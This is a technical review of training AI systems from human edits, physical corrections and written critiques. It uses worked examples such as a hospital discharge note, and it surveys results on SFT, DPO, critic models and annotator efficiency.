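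A language model can drift in a similar way, because it chooses each word based on the words it has already written. Unlike a summary written from scratch, an edit shows what should follow the parts of the draft that the annotator kept. But it doesn't show how to recover from a mistake, because the annotator removes the mistake. To teach recovery, a developer could leave the mistake in and ask the annotator to continue from there.

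### Simulated tests against other kinds of feedback

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot study with 15 participants, also ran simulations in which a robot received six pieces of feedback on how to carry a cup of coffee. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than six pieces of any one kind, or three each of any two kinds. Among the versions with only one or two kinds, corrections alone and corrections with demonstrations did best.

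The researchers think corrections did well partly because the robot updated its reward model between corrections but received all its demonstrations before the first update. Updating after every demonstration might have narrowed the gap. The default order of demonstrations, corrections, then comparisons was based on the theorem of Bıyık and colleagues, so the results don't show whether that order is best.

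A larger test was less favourable to corrections. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. Each reward model learned from 10,000 pieces of one kind of feedback, and reinforcement learning then trained an agent on the model's scores. Other kinds often matched or beat comparisons, but descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations and actions, generally gave the best results.

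In the walking tasks, reward models trained on corrections or demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than those trained on other feedback. That didn't always matter, because a close match was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed. Moderate noise sometimes improved the results from corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs that were nearly the same.

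These corrections were very different from human edits, though. An expert program redid each segment from the start, and the researchers kept the new version if it scored higher. Each correction was therefore a full demonstration paired with the system's attempt. Unlike a person, the program had no reason to stay close to that attempt or to stop early. The test also used equal amounts of each kind of feedback, regardless of the effort it would have taken, so it can't show which kind is the best use of an annotator's time.

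### Three uses of one edit

Besides serving as a demonstration or a comparison, an edit can provide evidence about the reward function. Suppose a system drafts this hospital discharge note:

> The patient was admitted with pneumonia and given antibiotics. Her fever settled by the third day. She has no known allergies. She went home on day five.

The doctor changes it to:

> The patient was admitted with pneumonia and given doxycycline. Her fever settled by the third day. She is allergic to penicillin. She went home on day five, and her daughter will stay with her for a week.

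The drug and the allergy are in the patient's records, which the system had. The doctor learned about the daughter on the phone. Each use of the edit keeps different information:

| Use | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | All 37 words of the edited note | Which words the doctor changed |
| Comparison | The fact that the edited note is better than the draft | Which of the three changes made it better |
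| Evidence about reward, from the size of the edit | The number of words changed, 15 | What the changes were |
| Evidence about reward, from listed features | Gains in accuracy about allergies, detail about drugs and family information | The wording, and any quality not on the list |

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first three rows. When the edit is used as a demonstration, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the edited note and ignores the draft. This works well if the doctor's final version is close to ideal, but less well if the doctor stopped early or stayed too close to the draft.

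Direct preference optimization (DPO) can use the correction as a comparison, with the edited note as preferred and the draft as rejected. This assumes only that the doctor improved the note. The words before the first change cancel out in the loss, so training concentrates on what differs. But the edited note is ten words longer, so the model may simply learn to write longer notes.

The size of the edit can serve as a penalty. The developer trains a model to predict how much users will change a draft, then uses reinforcement learning to produce drafts that need fewer changes. This matches what a busy doctor wants, but the size of an edit doesn't reflect its importance. In the example, ten of the 15 changed words are about the daughter and four are about the allergy, so the potentially dangerous error counts for less than half as much as the missing family detail.

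A developer can also describe in words the preference that a user's edits show. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, infer such a description and use it when generating later responses, without retraining the model. In two tasks with GPT-4 simulating the user, this method beat the alternatives they tried.

### Inferring a goal from a push

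Robotics researchers developed the feature-based approach for situations where a person pushes a robot while it works. Many robots give way to a push and then return to their original path, so the person has to keep pushing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which extends work from 2017, instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong goal.

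As in Jeon and colleagues' model, the robot spreads the push along its planned path to work out what the person wants. It assumes that this intended path has a high reward but also stays fairly close to the planned one, because pushing takes effort. A small push therefore doesn't have to mean that the person wants only a small change. The robot then updates its feature weights:

new w = w + α · ( Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path) )

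Here w and Φ mean the same as in DemPref, and α sets the size of the update. If the person pushes a cup down towards the table, the weight on staying near the table rises. The robot then replans its path, so it keeps behaving differently after the person lets go.

Ten people corrected a real robot arm by pushing it during three household tasks, such as keeping a cup upright. They spent significantly less effort and less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it gave way but learned nothing. The researchers had told them what the correct behaviour was, so the study tests how well people can communicate a goal they are given, not how clearly they know their own.

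People also change things by accident. Someone who pushes a cup towards the table may pull it closer to their body as well, and the formula treats both changes as deliberate. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the feature that changed most. With a simulated person who made this mistake, the average number of time steps that needed correction fell from 5.24 to 3.56. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the two versions did equally well.

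The same shortcut could easily fail for text. The longest change in the discharge note concerns the daughter, so a developer who measured changes by the number of words changed would focus on the family arrangements and ignore the allergy.

### Complete and partial edits

Users of writing assistants edit drafts because they need the finished text, so the developer doesn't have to pay for their time. The lower limit in the cost model then matters much less, and even rare edits are worth collecting. But the developer can't control how thorough the users are.

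Misra and colleagues describe thoroughness by γ, the lowest probability that a user will turn a draft straight into the best possible response. They show that training by SFT on edits can leave an error that more data won't remove. Under their assumptions, the limit on this error is proportional to

(1 − γ) · D

where D is the distance between the starting model and the ideal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is 0.5, this product is 0.05 for users with a γ of 0.9, but 0.45 for users with a γ of 0.1. SFT on edits therefore needs either thorough users or a model that is already good, which is another reason to wait for usable output.

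The guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on γ, but it requires that the pairs cover a wide enough range of responses and that users are more likely to change a worse response into a better one than the reverse.

To test this, Misra and colleagues had a language model play a user with hidden preferences about summaries and emails, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. Complete edits applied all the user's preferences for that type of text, while partial edits applied only some. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then tested it on 200 new requests from a user who always made complete edits. The table gives the average amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

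| Training | Summaries, complete edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, complete edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, partial edits hurt SFT, and on summaries it was hardly better than no training. DPO did better with partial edits, but with complete edits of summaries it was worse than no training. Combining the two losses worked very well for summaries but failed for partially edited emails. Misra and colleagues also kept several trained models and used the edits from new requests to choose which one should respond. This avoided the failure on emails (0.37) but did somewhat worse on summaries than combining the losses.

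These results are good evidence against putting hurried users' edits straight into SFT, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative. The models trained with DPO or both losses tended to repeat themselves until they reached the output limit, and the researchers had to cut the repetition before scoring. They also left out reinforcement learning on the size of the edit because it was hard to implement.

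### Edits based on information the system lacked

Even a complete and careful edit can be a bad training example. The system that drafted the discharge note couldn't have known about the daughter. SFT on the edited note would train it to mention relatives' plans anyway, and in other notes it would have to invent them.

This problem is common. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient visits from a commercial product that drafts notes from clinicians' conversations with patients. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited had at least one edit that the system's inputs didn't support. Such edits may well be correct, since clinicians also examine patients and talk to colleagues.

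Real edits of this kind aren't public, so the researchers built a substitute from 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small models drafted summaries of each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. The researchers then trained each model on the edited versions of its own drafts.

SFT on the raw edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the records. For Qwen2.5 7B, a score for shared medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. A developer who measured only similarity to clinicians' summaries would have missed the drop in accuracy.

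To undo the unsupported edits before training, GPT-5.5 split each revision into separate changes and checked each against the patient's records. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary more faithful to the records than the summary from the model trained on unfiltered edits. They judged the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the untrained one in nine cases.

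Ten admissions is a small sample, and the filter makes mistakes. For one model's drafts, the filter's judgments about whether the records supported an edit matched clinicians' 78% of the time. Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's personal style, but the filter's judgments matched experts' on only 52% of those. Removing them made two of the models more faithful to the records but less similar to the clinicians' summaries, so some of those edits were probably useful.

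Filtering is likely to matter more as a system improves, for the same reason that false alarms make up a growing share of critiques. Suppose doctors add one unsupported fact to 40% of notes, however good the draft is. If the average draft has four real errors, about 9% of all changes are unsupported. If a better system averages only 0.4 errors per draft, half of all changes are unsupported. The developer could also make some of these unsupported edits useful by giving the system more of what the doctor knows, such as a record of the phone call.

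## Using critiques to direct revision and judgement

An edit shows what an annotator changed, while a critique can also give the reason. The doctor who added the daughter to the discharge note could instead have commented that a note should say who will be at home, if the system has that information. A model could apply that rule to other patients without making up relatives.

A critique can guide a revision, which then serves as a demonstration or as the better output in a comparison. Critiques can also be used to train a model to criticise or judge outputs, or to help a person choose between two outputs.

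### One comment, three uses

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. Its closing words call him "Minecraft Steve", a clue that the kingdom is in a video game. A model summarises the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

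To use the comment for revision, the developer gives a model the story, the summary and the comment, and asks for a new summary. The new version places the kingdom in Minecraft and changes little else. The developer then trains the original model on the story and the new summary, without the comment, so that the model learns to get the setting right on the first attempt.

To train a critic, the developer trains a model to write the comment when given the story and the faulty summary. The comment can also help train a judge. If the judge prefers a different summary, the developer can check whether the judge's reasons include the video game.

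The developer shows the comment to an annotator choosing between the faulty summary and one that mentions Minecraft. Suppose that without the comment, annotators miss the clue 40% of the time and then guess. They pick the better summary 80% of the time, so each choice carries 0.28 bits of information. If the comment reduces misses to 10%, they are right 95% of the time and each choice carries 0.71 bits.

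| Use | What the developer trains on | What the model must do first | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | The new summary | Write a draft worth fixing and act on a comment | After a first round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) |
| Critic or judge | The comment, or a verdict checked against it | Understand the task well enough to find faults | Before or during reinforcement learning |
| Help for an annotator | The annotator's choice | Write comments that inform more often than they mislead | Once annotators start to miss faults |

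Saunders and colleagues collected their data in a similar order. They trained a model on human-written summaries, then asked people to criticise and revise its summaries. They then trained the model on those critiques and asked people to judge whether the critiques it wrote were helpful.

### What a score leaves out

Unlike a comparison, a comment can name the fault and its place. Suppose a summary has five sentences and exactly one fault, which could be any of four kinds. If all 20 possibilities are equally likely, a comment that identifies the sentence and the fault carries 4.3 bits, while a comparison carries at most one. (Some of the 4.3 bits concern only this summary, as with edits.)

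In this example, reducing the comment to a good-or-bad mark would lose all of its information, because every summary has a fault and would get the same mark. A finer score keeps more, but a summary that omits the video game and one that invents a battle might both get 4 out of 7. A model trained on those scores would have to find out by trial and error what to change.

### Turning comments into revisions

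Scheurer and colleagues call their version of this method "imitation learning from language feedback". An annotator describes a summary's most important shortcoming, a second model writes five revisions, and a language model picks the one that best addresses the comment. After fine-tuning on the chosen revisions, the developer can repeat the process with the model's new summaries.

Critiques can direct revision only if the revising model can act on them. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to remove up to three named words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a model with 6.7 billion. Newer small models are more capable. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had an eight-billion-parameter Llama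 model revise its own answers. A developer could try a few dozen comments on the model before paying for thousands.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger human dataset. Over 7,000 annotators wrote comments of two to ten sentences on model responses, and the final dataset has comments on 81,642 responses. Other annotators used these comments to edit responses, producing 14,461 usable edits. The researchers didn't request edits to responses that most annotators had called perfect or not helpful, which fits the two limits on when correcting is worthwhile.

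The researchers trained one model to write comments on responses and another to edit the responses accordingly. On Arena Hard, an automatically judged set of difficult requests, adding both models raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged. The researchers suspect that SFT encouraged this, because human editors keep most of the original text, so a model can get a low loss by copying. Reinforcement learning stopped the copying, using a reward model trained on pairs that ranked a good edit above an unchanged response or an edit that ignored the comments.

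It is less clear how much the comments contribute. In Scheurer and colleagues' study, evaluators preferred revisions to the original summaries 59.4% of the time even when the model had seen no comment. With a comment the figure was 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Comments did make the revisions more focused. Revisions made with a comment fixed the most important problem 49.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for those made without one.

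In *HelpSteer3*, an editing model trained without comments scored 67.4 on easy requests, compared with 64.4 for one trained with them. On the harder requests in Arena Hard, it scored lower, at 84.5 compared with 86.4, though the margins of error overlap. Comments may therefore matter most when the model can't find the fault by itself, and a developer could save annotators' time by first asking the model to improve its drafts unaided.

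The developer also has to decide how to train on the revisions. After SFT on 5,000 of them, Scheurer and colleagues' model beat human-written summaries 31.3% of the time. SFT on the annotators' summaries gave 28.9%, but the difference was within the margin of error. Matching that result is still good, because evaluators considered the annotators' summaries better than the revisions. The researchers suggest that revisions are easier for a model to imitate because a model wrote them.

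CH-Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit from SFT on revised answers. The model's score on a rating scale based on human choices went from 1383 to 1377. Training it to prefer each revised answer to its original raised the score to 1612. They had only 277 revised answers, and their starting model already followed instructions, so it probably had less to gain from imitation than the base model that Scheurer and colleagues used.

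### Training critics and judges

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a generative reward model (here called a judge) writes a critique of two outputs before choosing between them. Developers usually train judges by rewarding the right choice. But with only two options, a judge can easily be right for a bad reason, and training then reinforces that reason.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often model judges choose the response that people preferred but give a flawed critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the preferred response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a judge with seven billion parameters. The problem was rare in maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. However, a critique counted as flawed if it shared too few main points with a human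 one, so a sound reason that the annotator hadn't mentioned could count against the judge.

One method gives a judge extra reward when it makes the right choice and its critique overlaps enough with the human one. Because human critiques are expensive, a second model learns to predict the combined reward for comparisons without them. Judges trained this way did better than those trained only on choices.

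Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object that this method still reduces each critique to one number. Theirs turns a critique into a list of key points and checks the judge's critique against each one:

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points that the judge covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A judge that covers two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. Another model learns from the human critiques to write such lists for other comparisons. If all of a judge's attempts choose the wrong response, training shows one attempt which points it missed or got wrong and lets it try again, without revealing the right choice.

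They trained judges on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 had human critiques from the *HelpSteer3* project. The table gives average scores on seven tests.

| Reward during training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Right choice and overall overlap with human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Right choice and key points | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this comparison, the overall overlap score added almost nothing, while checking key points added about three points. This seems to support the objection to scores, but in another test the Gemma judge still averaged 69.3 without the second attempts, the only part of training that shows the judge its mistakes in words. So most of the improvement remained when training used the critique only as a number. A score can keep much of the critique's useful information if it comes from checking separate points.

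Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 and found that judges improved as the number rose. They kept all 60,000 choices in every run, so the critiques were always extra work. The test doesn't show whether annotators should have spent that time on more comparisons.

### Helping people to compare

Annotators start to miss a model's mistakes once it writes long programs or summarises long documents. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well on it.

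Inserting bugs gave the contractors a known fault to look for, which is the same idea as using a known goal to estimate an annotator's reliability. When the contractors ranked critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less often, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although they typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. For naturally occurring errors, annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critiques reported fewer false bugs than the model alone, and covered more of the real problems than contractors without help.

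McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that an annotator had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second annotator rated answers that had been called flawless that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from which answers the critic flagged. Even so, a critic that identifies answers worth rechecking is useful to a developer who can't have every answer checked twice.

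Saunders and colleagues measured how help affects both time and results. Annotators looked for faults in summaries of long texts, with or without critiques from a model:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Faults reported per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 |

In a related test, some summaries contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Annotators found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (71% and 73%), so they weren't just accepting every suggestion.

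Finding faults is a different task from choosing the better summary, though. Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques helped people compare summaries, using the combined judgement of five people as the right answer. Critiques made comparisons faster, but only those written by people clearly improved accuracy. The improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. Models have become much better critics since 2022, so the result might be different now.

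Neither team trained a model on the comparisons that annotators made with help. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. Like other shared biases, these would inflate agreement between annotators.

### Critiques written by models

Much of the recent work on training with critiques uses no human critics. It can show how best to use critiques, but it provides little evidence on whether people should spend their time writing them.

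Song and colleagues used a model with 235 billion parameters to criticise the answers of one with eight billion. They wanted the smaller model to do better on its first attempt, because users rarely provide a critique. But after ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations that included critiques, it solved 35% of a set of logic puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 37% after training without critiques.

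The first of two remedies lets the model answer again after reading the critique, then trains it to give the successful second answer to the original question. The method scores each second answer by subtracting the average reward of the first answers from its own reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and that one of four first answers is right and all four second answers are. Each second answer then scores 0.75, so the model learns from all four, whereas comparing the second answers only with each other would score them all 0 and teach the model nothing.

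The other remedy trains the model to predict the critique. The two methods solved 80% and 88% of the puzzles. The gains were smaller on 500 maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 55% and 57%.

The first method did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. However, *Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports that such a verdict alone led to some successful revisions on problems that models had failed in all four attempts after reinforcement learning. Part of a critique's value may therefore come from prompting the model to try again, which would fit the improvement from revising without comments.

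*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses critiques instead of answers as the training targets in SFT. The model reads a question and a flawed answer and learns to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that answer. The method beat ordinary SFT by 4% to 10% on six maths tests. Critiques of maths often explain the right method, so the model may have learned some maths from GPT-4o as well as how to criticise.

The critic's ability could also matter. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a model trained on its own critiques scored 33.3% on a maths competition after one round of correction, while one trained on critiques from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems.

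### Critiques and comparisons at equal human time

The most direct test would have two groups of annotators work the same number of hours, one writing critiques and the other making comparisons, and then compare the resulting models. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Scheurer and colleagues collected 5,000 critiques and 5,000 comparisons, but the two sets may not have taken the same amount of time.

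They used the comparisons to train a reward model, which picked the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. This method beat SFT on the revisions. Combining the two worked best, and evaluators preferred the result to human-written summaries 50.8% of the time. But picking from 64 summaries takes much more computation per request, so these results don't isolate the effect of the kind of feedback either.

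CH-Wang and colleagues come closest to an equal-time test. Their annotators read two long answers to a question about a document, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. They also chose the better answer. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a comparison between the new version and the previous one.

The whole procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for choosing alone. Four people then judged the trained models' answers to 40 new questions. The model trained on the rewriting steps scored 1634, and the one trained on ordinary choices scored 1465. A lead of that size means people would prefer the first model's answer about 73% of the time. In the same time, annotators could make about 9% more ordinary choices, but those probably wouldn't close the gap.

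The result is still uncertain, because the 95% interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points. The time difference of 36 seconds is also surprisingly small, given that annotators highlighted about ten passages per pair and ticked almost four reasons for each. Marking passages may have replaced some of the thinking that a plain choice requires. The number of training pairs doesn't explain the lead, since cutting the rewriting steps to match the number of ordinary choices barely changed the score (1620).

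A bigger gap in the experiment is that CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test a model that rewrote its answers without human comments. Scheurer and colleagues found that such rewriting helped considerably, so some of the 169-point lead may come from rewriting alone rather than from the annotators' highlights. A developer repeating the test should include that version.

Comments can also save time when the output takes long to inspect. In the robot study where people gave instructions such as moving farther from the stove, Yang and colleagues found language feedback 11.3% more time-efficient than comparisons. People had to watch two movements to make a comparison but only one to comment. However, the robot first had to learn which phrases go with which changes in movement, from examples that someone has to provide.
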